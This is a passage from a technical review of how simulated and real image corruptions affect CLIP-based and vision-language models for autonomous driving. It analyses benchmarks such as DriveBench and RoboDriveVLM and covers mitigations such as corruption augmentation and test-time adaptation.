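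Without fine-tuning, the same CLIP model got 6.6% right, or 9.7% when the prompts also described where each sign appears and what it requires. The good result therefore depended on fine-tuning and does not apply to a frozen encoder given a few phrases. Each sign had also already been cropped from the scene, whereas in a full frame the model would first have to find it.

Detectors built on CLIP have to do that, and they are less robust. Pathak and colleagues tested RegionCLIP, which adapts CLIP to parts of an image, on their pixelated photographs. The smaller version kept 35% of its score on clean images and the larger one 46%, while GLIP kept 56%. Both RegionCLIP models use convolutional encoders, and they found that the type of encoder mattered more than the training data or the rest of the detector, so this comparison does not show whether CLIP's training with captions makes detectors less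 robust.

There is little labelled evidence from road scenes about sensor noise. DeepBench includes it, but only on cropped images, and Cheng and Li combine it with darkness. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) tested three text-driven detectors on everyday photographs with corruptions that included three kinds of noise. OWL-ViT, which builds on a CLIP-type encoder, lost accuracy steeply between severities 1 and 4, while Grounding DINO declined more gradually. Neither result shows how noise affects CLIP's interpretation of a whole street at night, when noise and darkness occur together and scores on real images are already at their worst.

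## Corrupted images in models that answer questions and plan trajectories

Blur or darkness in an image does not make a generative vision-language model's written answers less fluent. If the model describes a pedestrian, a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether the image showed one. Tests of these models therefore have to check both whether an answer is correct and whether it depended on the image.

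### From image features to sentences

In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's patch vectors enter the language model as vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of the same kind as those that stand for words. Flamingo, an earlier design that Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, describe, instead adds attention layers inside the language model to bring in the image features. Either way, the language model writes its answer $y$ to a question $q$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probability

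$$P(y\mid h,q)=\prod_t P(y_t\mid h_1,\dots,h_n,\,q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, so the model can always produce a next word, whatever the patch vectors contain. The grammar and much of the typical content of a driving answer come from the language model's training on text.

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal guesser would do with a damaged picture $x$:

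$$P(y\mid x,q)\propto P(y\mid q)\,P(x\mid y,q).$$

If fog makes a turning car look about the same as one going straight, the image no longer helps distinguish the two answers, so the model gives the most common answer to the question. That is a sensible guess, since most cars go straight, but it is misleading if the model presents it as something visible in the image. A model will reply that the image is too poor to tell only if its training made that reply likely.

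The damage also depends on the question. Usama and colleagues applied 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to two general question sets, TextVQA-C, about words in a picture, and GQA-C, about objects and their relations. LLaVA-1.5's performance dropped most under defocus blur and snow on the text questions, and under frost and impulse noise on the object questions. Motion blur did comparatively little harm to the object questions. Usama and colleagues suggest that transformers rely mainly on coarse image structure, which fits these results because blur removes the thin strokes of letters but leaves the outline of a lorry. In a blurred driving scene, such a model might still report the lorry in front but misread the sign beside it.

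### DriveBench

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models use the image when they answer driving questions. They took 200 moments from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from cars with six cameras, and adapted questions from DriveLM, a question set written for those recordings. Each moment appears in one clean version and 15 corrupted ones, for a total of 19,200 frames ($200\times6\times16$). The main test uses only 1,261 of the 20,498 question-answer pairs. The other 19,237 name the corruption or ask about it.

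The main test has four tasks. Perception has 200 multiple-choice questions about whether the object at given image coordinates is going ahead, turning left or turning right, and 200 open questions about the surroundings. Prediction has 61 open questions about what other road users will do, planning has 600 open questions about what the car should do, and behaviour has 200 multiple-choice questions about the car's speed and steering.

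Five corruptions imitate weather and lighting: brightness, darkness with added noise, fog, snow and rain. Two imitate water and an obstacle on the lens. Three imitate sensor failures: a dead camera, lost frames and wrong colour saturation. The rest are motion blur, zoom blur, bit errors, a reduced colour palette and heavy H.265 video compression. In a further condition, every image is black.

The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions. "Relative" marks an encoder trained on images and text much as CLIP was, or initialized from such an encoder.

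| Model | Image encoder | Clean | Mean of 15 corruptions (derived) | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 93.3 | 60.9 | |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 59.0 | 56.7 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, both sizes | CLIP | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | 55.0 | 44.1 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | CLIP | 54.5 | 48.6 | 17.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | CLIP | 56.5 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| DriveLM-Agent | CLIP | 40.0 | 38.8 | 23.0 |
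| Dolphins | CLIP | 7.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| InternVL2 | relative (InternViT) | 56.5 | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| Oryx | relative (from SigLIP) | 51.0 | 47.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | relative (from a later CLIP model) | 59.0 | about 58 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | relative (from a later CLIP model) | 60.0 | about 56 | 23.5 |

Corruption lowers people's scores by 32 points on average and no model's score by more than 11. Six of the twelve models do as well or nearly as well with black images as with clean ones: GPT-4o, both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5, the smaller Qwen2-VL, and Dolphins, which is rarely right in any condition.

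Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 both use a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, yet on DriveBench with black images, one gets 17.5% right and the other 58.5%. The difference must come mostly from the language models and their training, so DriveBench's results are weak evidence of how robust CLIP itself is. The models it tests also date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones.

The human results come from 15 of the 200 moments. People got five of 15 questions right in fog, which is compatible with a true accuracy of 15% to 58%. Xie and colleagues also varied the moments between corruptions to stop people from remembering the clean picture, so some corruptions may have had easier questions. People did slightly better on the behaviour questions in rain (73%) than on clean images (67%), a sign of how noisy such small samples are. Their average drop in accuracy on perception questions is too large to attribute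 to chance, but the human ranking of the 15 corruptions is unreliable.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to score answers to the open questions, and the explanations that accompany multiple-choice answers, out of 100. Across the twelve models and four tasks, the average score on corrupted images is at least 90% of the clean score in 38 of 48 cases. With black images, this is still true in 26 cases. GPT-4o's planning score, for example, is 75.8 on clean images, 75.4 on corrupted ones and 73.2 on black ones. In the other 22 cases, black images lower the score by more than 10%, and some of the drops are drastic. The large Qwen2-VL falls from 49.4 to 5.6 on prediction, so Xie and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a close match across tasks and models.

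### What a stable score can mean

Xie and colleagues attribute good scores on black images, which show nothing of the scene, to general knowledge and cues in the question. The perception questions name a camera and give coordinates, and a vehicle near the middle of the front view is usually going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answers "going ahead" to every perception question in every condition, regardless of these cues. If models also answer questions about foggy images without relying on the image, their stable scores there don't measure how well they see in fog.

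This argument is persuasive, but the choice of questions weakens the test of it. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers because "going ahead" was the answer to nearly 79% of DriveLM's behaviour questions, and they compare the perception results with a guessing rate of 33%. Yet LLaVA-1.5 always answers "going ahead" and scores 50%, so that answer is still correct for half of the perception questions. The best model scores only ten points higher.

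Suppose a model reads the answer off the picture in a share $v$ of cases and otherwise guesses, with a success rate $b$. Its accuracy is

$$A=v+(1-v)\,b.$$

With $b=0.5$ and a clean accuracy of 59%, $v$ is 0.18. If a corruption halved what the model could read from the images, accuracy would fall to 54.5%. The standard error on 200 questions is 3.5 points, so this 4.5-point drop would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Much of the apparent resilience may therefore just mean that the models read little from the images even when they were clean.

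Accuracy on the black images directly measures the guessing rate, $b$. For GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and the smaller Qwen2-VL, $b$ is about as high as the clean accuracy, so seeing the picture does not measurably improve accuracy on these questions. The answers may still differ, though, because a model could get different questions right with and without the image. Comparing the answers one by one, or scoring only the vehicles that were turning, would show much more clearly whether a model uses the image or guesses from habit.

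Several other models score below the 33% expected from random guessing when given black images, perhaps because many of their replies declined to choose an option. The large Qwen2-VL gets 39% right with a dead camera and 29.5% with lost frames, both of which black out images, but averages about 59% under the other 13 corruptions. If it stops answering when a camera goes dark, it is doing what a driver would want, but its refusals are scored as errors. Cheng and Li's software similarly marked most of Qwen2-VL's safety replies on Cityscapes as wrong because it could not find a yes or no in them.

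Xie and colleagues also argue that the scoring is weak, and their examples support this. The large Qwen2-VL scored 58 for a prediction from a clean image and 81 for a vaguer one from an image with simulated snow. Asked what to do about an object behind the car on the left, it scored 43 with the image and 77 without it, when it guessed that the object was "likely a pedestrian or a stationary object". One GPT-4o answer scored 86 when the judge had only the reference answer and a scoring guide, 65 when the judge also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

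If the judge cannot reliably distinguish grounded answers from invented ones, its stable scores do not show either that the models are robust or that they rely on habit, because a model might give worse answers in fog and still get the same score. The evidence for habit therefore has to come from results that do not involve the judge: LLaVA-1.5's single answer, the accuracy with black images, and replies that describe things that were not visible. For example, when simulated water covered the lens, most models listed traffic lights and pedestrians that could not be seen.

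The corruption itself can also be a misleading cue. Under motion blur, GPT-4o tended to predict that the car was driving fast. In the example Xie and colleagues print, this prediction happened to match the reference answer and received 100 points.

When asked to identify the corruption, the smaller Qwen2-VL was right in 77% of weather cases and LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) in 80% of blur cases, though most models did much worse on transmission errors. When the driving question mentioned the corruption, accuracy usually fell, by 13 points for GPT-4o in darkness and by 37 for LLaVA-NeXT with water on the lens. Some replies to these questions stated that the image did not allow an answer.

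Xie and colleagues conclude that the models can detect corruption but acknowledge it only when prompted. The identification test supports the claim that they can detect it. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because a question that mentions a camera crash might trigger a cautious reply even when the image is clean. Adding the same words to questions about clean images would show how much of the caution comes from the text.

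### Planned paths under camera faults

Some generative models output a path for the car instead of an explanation. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested such planners on corrupted nuScenes recordings. They measured the distance between the planned and recorded positions over three seconds, and how often the planned path would have led to a collision. The car never followed the planned paths, so an early mistake could not put it in a worse position. Xie and colleagues had avoided evaluating trajectories because of known problems with this kind of test.

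None of the planners uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder. UniAD and VAD are conventional driving networks without a language model. Liao and colleagues built their own planner on LLaVA-Interleave, whose encoder is SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. They also rebuilt two published systems, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, on the same model. The values for corrupted images below are averages over six corruptions (darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion) at three strengths each.

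| Planner | Image encoder | Path error in metres, clean → corrupted | Collisions in %, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | ResNet | 0.66 → 0.94 | 0.13 → 0.65 |
| VAD | ResNet | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.22 → 0.52 |
| DriveVLM, rebuilt | SigLIP | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.45 |
| OpenEMMA, rebuilt | SigLIP | 0.95 → 1.09 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | SigLIP | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.18 → 0.25 |
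| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | SigLIP | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.14 → 0.18 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that planners with a language model withstand sensor corruption better than those without one. The collision rates support this conclusion, since those of the language-based planners rise by at most about 60%, while that of UniAD, which has no language model, rises fivefold. The path errors do not show a consistent advantage. They grow by 19% for VAD, which also lacks a language model, by 18% for DriveVLM and by 31% for the camera-only RoboDriveVLM. The collision rates are also based on few collisions, as UniAD's rate of 0.13% on uncorrupted input corresponds to only seven or eight in a test of under 6,000 frames.

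OpenEMMA's stability probably has little to do with vision. Its path error is 1.09 metres in weak, medium and strong darkness. In the rebuilt version, the step that predicts the path receives the car's speed and curvature over the past five seconds and the model's written description of the scene, but not the image, so a corrupted image can affect the path only through that description. Past motion seems to keep OpenEMMA's results stable, as "going ahead" does in DriveBench.

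Darkness was the most harmful image corruption for RoboDriveVLM. At the strongest level, it raised the path error of the camera-only version from 0.43 to 0.89 metres. The version with extra sensors, including lidar, did no better, at 0.91 metres, although Liao and colleagues had left its lidar data unchanged because darkness does not affect lidar. An intact sensor is evidently not enough if the model does not rely on it more when the images degrade. In the strongest fog, however, the error was 0.44 metres with the extra sensors and 0.75 without them, even though the lidar data were foggy too.

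Image corruption almost never stopped the planners from producing a usable path. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM gave at most one invalid output per condition, and OpenEMMA gave about as many as on clean images. The paths were still well formed but less accurate, as were the sentences that models produced from corrupted images.

The most dramatic figures in *RoboDriveVLM* do not show how image corruption affects a vision-language model. The collision rate of 908% of the clean value belongs to UniAD, which has no language model, under a "motion" corruption that Liao and colleagues produce by zooming. Their text attributes a figure of 598% to RoboDriveVLM, but it belongs to the camera-only version, and the version with lidar and radar reaches 437%. Both of these figures come from "transmission corruption", which deletes words from the text instructions and leaves the images unchanged. Their "bit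 errors" also affect the text, by scrambling characters, whereas DriveBench's bit errors damage the image.

Missing words in the text input raised the camera-only path error to 1.92 metres, more than twice the error in the strongest darkness. Scrambled characters raised DriveVLM's error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres. A planner whose error rises more when a few words are missing than when the image is nearly black depends heavily on its text input, so a small response to bad images is not by itself evidence of good vision.

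### Confidence under corruption

A wrong answer does less harm if the model also reports low confidence, because the car can then slow down or check another sensor. Mammen and colleagues tested whether models report low confidence when they are wrong, using five models of at most ten billion parameters and simulated glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. One of the five, LLaVA-OneVision, uses SigLIP as its image encoder. They do not name the encoders of the other four, so there is no basis for attributing any of the results to CLIP.

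They measured two different qualities of confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To calculate the expected calibration error, one sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate. Mammen and colleagues give each answer an uncertainty score that also accounts for how much the important parts of the image contributed. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is chance.

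The clearest results come from 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as how many vehicles are present or what an object is doing. Glare reduced accuracy the most in three of the five models. All values in the table are percentages. Implied confidence is accuracy plus calibration error. It equals a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every group.

| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | Calibration error, clean → glare | Implied confidence (derived) | AUROC, clean → glare |
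|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 92 → 93 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 93 → 93 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 74 → 78 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 69 → 67 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 59 → 58 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

Qwen3.5 loses almost 13 points of accuracy, but its implied confidence does not fall. LLaVA-OneVision's implied confidence rises, while its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones drops almost to chance. A system that slows down only when confidence is low would get no warning from either model.

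The other corruptions did less harm, and their effects varied. Motion blur lowered Alpamayo's score by 5.8 points and Qwen3.5's by only 0.6. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving questions, became slightly more accurate under all four corruptions, but its AUROC fell each time. As in DriveBench, accuracy can stay steady or rise while the connection between the picture and the answer gets worse.

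On a sample of 1,000 questions from another set, taken from the French driving theory test, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. These questions often test knowledge of the rules, so a model may need little from the image. The AUROC was also close to chance, between 49% and 57%, in every condition including clean images, so the corruptions could not lower it much. On a third set, about distances and headings, accuracy on clean images was between 9% and 18%, and the corruptions had mixed effects. A fourth set has only 50 questions, so Qwen3.5's apparent improvement from 42% to 50% under glare is a net gain of four correct answers.

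Mammen and colleagues infer from the above-chance AUROC values on nuScenes that the models still use corrupted images to some extent. This is plausible, but the values could also be above chance because some questions are easier than others. A model might be more confident in its yes-or-no answers than in its counts, and more often right about them, without using the image. Mammen and colleagues did not report a test with black images, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

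### Real bad weather

DriveBench, *RoboDriveVLM* and Mammen and colleagues' study add their corruptions by computer. Newer question sets use recordings made in bad weather. *AD2-Bench* (2025) has 10,000 real road images in adverse conditions and 70,000 question-answer pairs that experts wrote by hand. For 5,406 samples, the annotations cover each reasoning step from perception to conclusion, so evaluators can find the step where an answer went wrong.

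*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real fog, rain, snow and low light from K-Radar, a dataset in which camera, lidar and radar recorded the same scenes. It labels each object as fully, partly or not observable by each sensor. Its more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions, about some 1,300 frames, ask which sensor gives the most reliable view, where objects are, which of them are dangerous and whether a given path is safe. Unlike DriveBench, it can therefore give a model credit for recognising that the camera missed a car that the radar detected.

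Yan and colleagues found that existing models judge observability poorly and have trouble identifying risky areas and safe paths. Many still choose a cautious action such as slowing down. This looks like another common answer that scores points without much understanding of the scene. Slowing down in fog is usually right, but a model that cannot locate the danger has no basis for deciding when to brake hard or which way to steer.

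Generative models drafted both the observability labels and the questions, so the labels are not fully independent of the kind of model being tested. People with doctoral-level training then checked the questions against the sensor data and corrected errors. The tested models also received lidar and radar data as top-down images, an unusual kind of image for most of them. Some failures may therefore come from difficulty reading these images rather than from the weather.

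*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (2026) comes closest to testing what a hazard score is meant to measure. It has 509 dashcam-style video clips, each with a human-written description of the scene and human labels for the weather and any hazardous event. Because weather and hazards are labeled separately, researchers can count the hazards a model misses in winter conditions without using the model's own judgment of a clear image as the reference.

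## Ways to reduce or detect the degradation

A developer can train a model on damaged images, adjust it while the car drives, repair the images before the model sees them, or detect the damage and rely on something else. The evidence is best for training on damaged images, but most of it comes from path planners and object detectors, so it applies only indirectly to a CLIP hazard score.

### Training on corrupted images

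In corruption augmentation, the developer adds blurred or darkened copies of the training images and keeps the original correct answers. The network's performance then drops less on images with similar damage. The difficult question is how far this benefit extends to corruptions absent from training, and a recent driving benchmark measures this in unusual detail.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, compared planners that use a vision-language model to produce a path for the next four seconds. They scored each path on 12,146 recorded scenes with

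$$\text{score}=100\,N\,A\,\frac{5P+5T+2C}{12},$$

where $N$ is for avoiding collisions, $A$ for staying in the drivable area, $P$ for progress, $T$ for time to collision and $C$ for comfort. A path that leaves the drivable area scores zero. Since good planners average about 91, losing one point can mean one more failed path in every 90 scenes or so. Other road users do not react to the planned path.

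The training corruptions were Gaussian blur with a 4-pixel radius and halved brightness. The "new" corruptions in the table are motion blur, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. The weather column averages results under simulated fog, rain, snow and overexposure. The first and third planners were trained without corrupted images. "2B" and "8B" are the sizes of the vision-language models in billions of parameters.

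| Planner | Clean score | Loss, trained corruptions | Loss, new corruptions | Loss, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean training | 91.02 | 2.42 | 1.77 | 2.61 |
| DriveBase (2B, augmented) | 91.05 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 2.41 |
| ReCogDrive-8B, clean training | 90.91 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 2.53 |
| DriveBase-8B (augmented) | 91.24 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 2.39 |
| DriveBase+ (8B, augmented and adapted) | 91.27 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 2.36 |

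Augmentation cuts the drop in score under the trained corruptions by about two thirds in the 2B planner and by half in the 8B one, without lowering the score on clean images. It helps much less with weather. DriveBase+ averages 86.02 in simulated snow, while another published planner, Qwen-Drive, averages 88.72 despite a lower clean score. In a separate test before the final training stage, augmentation also reduced the drop under new corruptions, but almost all of the improvement was on motion blur, which is similar to the blur used in training. A developer who wants protection against sensor noise should therefore include noisy images in the training data.

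Later training can also change a planner's robustness. These planners first imitate recorded driving and then improve by reinforcement learning on clean images. After the first stage, the augmented 2B planner scored only 0.38 points lower under the corruptions it was trained on than on clean images. The second stage widened this gap by 0.46 points, which Fu and colleagues call an erosion of robustness. The planner's average score on corrupted images still rose from 86.18 to 90.07 in that stage, but its clean score rose slightly more.

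### Adaptation compared with augmentation

DriveBase+ had three more rounds of training than DriveBase-8B. During those rounds, Fu and colleagues also adjusted the vision-language model through small added weight matrices, a step they call adaptation. Unlike the test-time adaptation described below, it happens before deployment. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of the corrupted images, they ran the extra rounds in four ways, all starting from an 8B planner already trained on blurred and darkened images.

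| Vision-language model | Images in the extra rounds | Loss, training strength | Loss, stronger blur and darkness | Loss, stronger new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | clean | 0.52 | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Frozen | augmented | 0.48 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| Adapted | clean | 0.65 | 2.27 | 1.82 |
| Adapted | augmented (DriveBase+) | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.74 |

The extra corrupted images make no difference when the model is frozen. Adapting the model on clean images makes it more fragile under strong blur and darkness, while adapting it on corrupted images makes it clearly less fragile. The benefit is again limited to the families of corruption used in training. When Fu and colleagues added motion blur, compression and noise to the extra rounds, adaptation also reduced the loss under stronger versions of those three.

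Their measurements of the planner's input features are consistent with the weak link between embedding drift and decisions. Averaged over several strengths of blur, the cosine distance between clean and blurred features is 0.373 for the original model and 0.359 for DriveBase+, a reduction of less than 4%. Yet DriveBase+ reduces the loss under strong blur and darkness by about a third. Blur still shifts the features almost as far, so most of the improvement must come from how they shift or how the planner uses them.

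In one example scene, DriveBase+ scores between 91.45 and 94.91 at every blur strength, while the frozen control declines to 86.37 at radius 5 and leaves the drivable area at radii 6 and 8. Fu and colleagues chose this scene by requiring DriveBase+ to succeed at every strength and the control to fail at the two highest, so it illustrates the kind of failure that adaptation can prevent but not how common that failure is. Over all scenes at radius 6, DriveBase+ loses 1.34 points and the control loses 2.32.

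A planner can also look robust because it hardly uses the camera, as DriveBench's tests with black images showed for several models. Fu and colleagues checked for this with plain grey images, which lowered DriveBase+'s score by 38 points. An early version of another planner, NoRD, lost only 0.30 points under the new corruptions, less than any other planner, but it also lost only 18.6 points on grey images.

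Fu and colleagues do not name the planners' image encoders, so these results are not direct evidence about CLIP. The main test also uses simulated corruptions. The recipe carried over to two planners of other designs, though it reduced OpenDriveVLA's path error by about half a centimetre. On real night recordings, OpenDriveVLA had a lower path error with augmentation than without it in both training runs.

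### CLIP inside an object detector

An earlier study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), did put CLIP's encoder into a driving system and train it on corrupted images. It also introduced RoboBEV, a benchmark for systems that turn several camera views into a map of the surroundings seen from above. RoboBEV applies eight corruptions to nuScenes at three strengths. The nuScenes detection score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a system finds with how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction and speed.

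They replaced the image encoder of BEVDet, one such system, with CLIP's. "Share kept" is the average score on corrupted images as a percentage of the score on clean images.

| Image encoder | Clean score | Share kept | Clean score, augmented | Share kept, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.350 | 58.5% | 0.333 | 82.1% |
| CLIP, frozen | 0.222 | 52.6% | 0.209 | 71.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with the detector | 0.361 | 59.1% | 0.343 | 80.8% |
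| CLIP, detector first, then both | 0.371 | 61.2% | 0.367 | 84.3% |

The frozen encoder performs worst on every measure, which fits the evidence that CLIP's features hold too little spatial detail. The best method is to train the detector on a frozen CLIP encoder and then fine-tune both, so that a randomly initialised detector does not disrupt what the encoder has learned. Multiplying the clean score by the share kept under corruption gives average corrupted scores of 0.205 for the original encoder and 0.227 for this method. Augmentation raises them to 0.273 and 0.309, a gain two to three times as large as that from the change to CLIP.

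The figures with augmentation overstate the method's benefit, because the test uses the same corruptions as the training. Xie and colleagues warn against using the benchmark this way. They also ran a fairer test with a different detector, FCOS3D, which they trained on daytime recordings and tested on real night ones. It scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Adding simulated corruptions to the training data raised the night score by 46% to 0.125, still less than a third of the daytime score. In real rain, the score rose only from 0.320 to 0.330.

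Some later systems train CLIP features on street scenes. Among these, the segmentation models that Chen and colleagues compared still did far worse at night than in fog, and Elhenawy and colleagues' system labels only whole scenes.

### Adapting CLIP while it runs

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model on the images it receives during use, with the model's own predictions in place of labels, so it needs no labelled corrupted images. It often updates the scale and offset values in the encoder's normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal signals within a standard range. Corruption changes the statistics of those signals, and updating these values can partly correct for the change.

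*Mint* builds on the observation that corruption makes all embeddings more alike. It tries to push the classes apart again, and works through the images in small batches:

1. CLIP embeds each image as $z_i$ and assigns it the best-matching class $c$. This guess, which may be wrong, is the pseudo-label.
2. The algorithm updates two running averages: $\bar z$, over all images so far, and $\bar z_c$, over the images with pseudo-label $c$.
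3. It computes how much closer the images are to their class average than to the overall average. For a single image this is $V=\|z_i-\bar z\|^2-\|z_i-\bar z_c\|^2$. For a batch, it averages $V$ within each class and then over the classes.
4. It calculates which change to the normalisation layers would increase $V$, averages that direction with those from all earlier batches, and takes one step along it.
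5. The adjusted encoder embeds the images again. A separate set of class averages, $\tilde z_c$, collects these new embeddings and corrects the text embeddings $t_c$:

$$\tilde t_c=\mathrm{normalise}\left(\frac{K_0}{K_0+K}\,t_c+\frac{K}{K_0+K}\,\tilde z_c\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of images so far and $K_0$ is 10,000, so the original phrases dominate at first.

6. The class with the most similar corrected text embedding is the prediction. The encoder then returns to its original state, and only the running averages carry over to the next batch.

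If we treat the averages as fixed, the gradient of $V$ with respect to $z_i$ is $2(\bar z_c-\bar z)$, so the step pushes the embedding away from the average image and towards the average of its predicted class. This strengthens the evidence when the prediction is right, but if a blurred cyclist gets the pseudo-label "a clear lane ahead", it pushes the frame towards the clear lanes. *Mint* therefore assumes in its theoretical argument that the first predictions are reasonably accurate.

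The table gives the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The middle column shows Tent, a 2021 method that adjusts normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. Its figures come from *Ramen* (2026), which starts from the same CLIP results.

| Corruption | CLIP | Tent | Mint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 27.4 | 36.3 | 33.0 |
| Shot noise | 29.4 | 38.0 | 34.3 |
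| Motion blur | 41.0 | 47.7 | 46.6 |
| Snow | 49.8 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| JPEG compression | 42.2 | 46.6 | 54.6 |
| Mean of all 15 | 39.6 | 46.7 | 47.0 |

*Mint* reports a lead of 3.1 points over the best earlier method, but it compares only methods designed for vision-language models. Tent, which is outside that group, comes within 0.3 points of Mint and does better on noise, the corruption that hurts CLIP most. Mint still has practical advantages. It needs 6.7 milliseconds per image in a test with a smaller encoder, against 2.1 for plain CLIP. It also still reaches 45.8% when images arrive one at a time, which avoids the two thirds of a second that a camera delivering 30 frames per second would need to fill the default batch of 20.

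Gains were small in the broadest comparison, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 20 methods, though not Mint, on ViT-B/16. Without adaptation, CLIP correctly classified 25.5% of corrupted ImageNet images and 66.7% of the originals. The best method, DeYO, raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 35.0% by adjusting normalisation layers. TPS, which adjusts the class embeddings and did best on natural shifts, gained less than two points on corruptions, and two methods fell below 5%.

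Such collapses can happen quickly. When Huang and colleagues let one method accumulate its updates without resetting the model, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images, or little more than a minute of driving video. Early mistakes changed the parameters, which led to more mistakes. Resets prevent the collapse but discard what the model has learned about the current conditions, so Mint keeps its averages.

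Neither Mint nor this comparison used driving images. Liao and colleagues cite several adaptation methods in their work on driving planners, but their planner uses SigLIP and produces paths, so their work would not show how adaptation affects a CLIP hazard score. Adaptation may also work differently on a car's video than on a shuffled test set, because hundreds of consecutive frames may show the same motorway. When Huang and colleagues made similar classes arrive together, most methods performed similarly to plain CLIP and got worse as the grouping became stronger.

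Mint's correction of the text embeddings causes another problem for hazard scores. At 30 frames per second, $K$ reaches 10,000 after five and a half minutes, and by then half the weight in each phrase's embedding comes from frames that CLIP assigned to that phrase. Image embeddings are much more similar to one another than to text embeddings, so the margins between phrases would change in size during the drive, and a threshold tuned on the original phrases would no longer apply.

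Generative models can also adapt at test time. To reduce descriptions of objects that are not there, *ClipTTT* (2026) trains small added weights on the incoming image, using CLIP's similarity score between the image and the generated text as a guide. This score rose under all 15 corruption types, most under snow and noise. Because the score also guides the training, the increase is weak evidence that the descriptions are correct, particularly when the corruption distorts CLIP's own embeddings.

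### Detecting damage without a clean image

If the degradation can't be avoided, the car should at least be able to detect it. Measuring embedding drift requires a clean copy of the same frame, which a moving car doesn't have.

The previous frame is the closest available substitute for a clean reference image. A mud splash changes the embedding abruptly between two frames, so a sudden jump could trigger a warning. However, entering a tunnel also causes a jump, and fog that thickens over ten minutes doesn't cause one because consecutive frames look almost the same. Comparing the current frame with a stored picture of the same road on a clear day would reveal the fog, but differences in traffic, season and time of day would also add to the distance between the embeddings.

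Simple image measurements can help detect degradation without a matching scene. Low average brightness indicates darkness, weak fine detail suggests blur, and the camera's exposure time and gain roughly indicate how much motion blur and noise to expect. These measurements take little compute and don't depend on CLIP. However, a featureless road also has little fine detail, so it can be misclassified as blurred, and a threshold that suits midday will trigger constant alarms at dusk.

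A third substitute compares the embedding $u$ with a collection of clean driving frames. If $\mu$ is their mean and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(u)=\sqrt{(u-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu)}$$

measures how unusual the frame is, allowing for the directions in which clean frames normally vary. It cannot distinguish a dirty lens from a kangaroo. For a system that should slow down in both cases this may be acceptable, but the alarm gives no reason to distrust the camera in particular.

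A small classifier trained on the embeddings, like those Ramos and colleagues used to identify JPEG compression levels, could be more specific. Prompting CLIP to name the corruption works much less well. Adachi and colleagues found that it could identify defocus blur, motion blur and fog fairly often but failed on most other corruptions. A monitor would therefore need labelled examples of each kind of damage, and might miss a kind it wasn't trained on.

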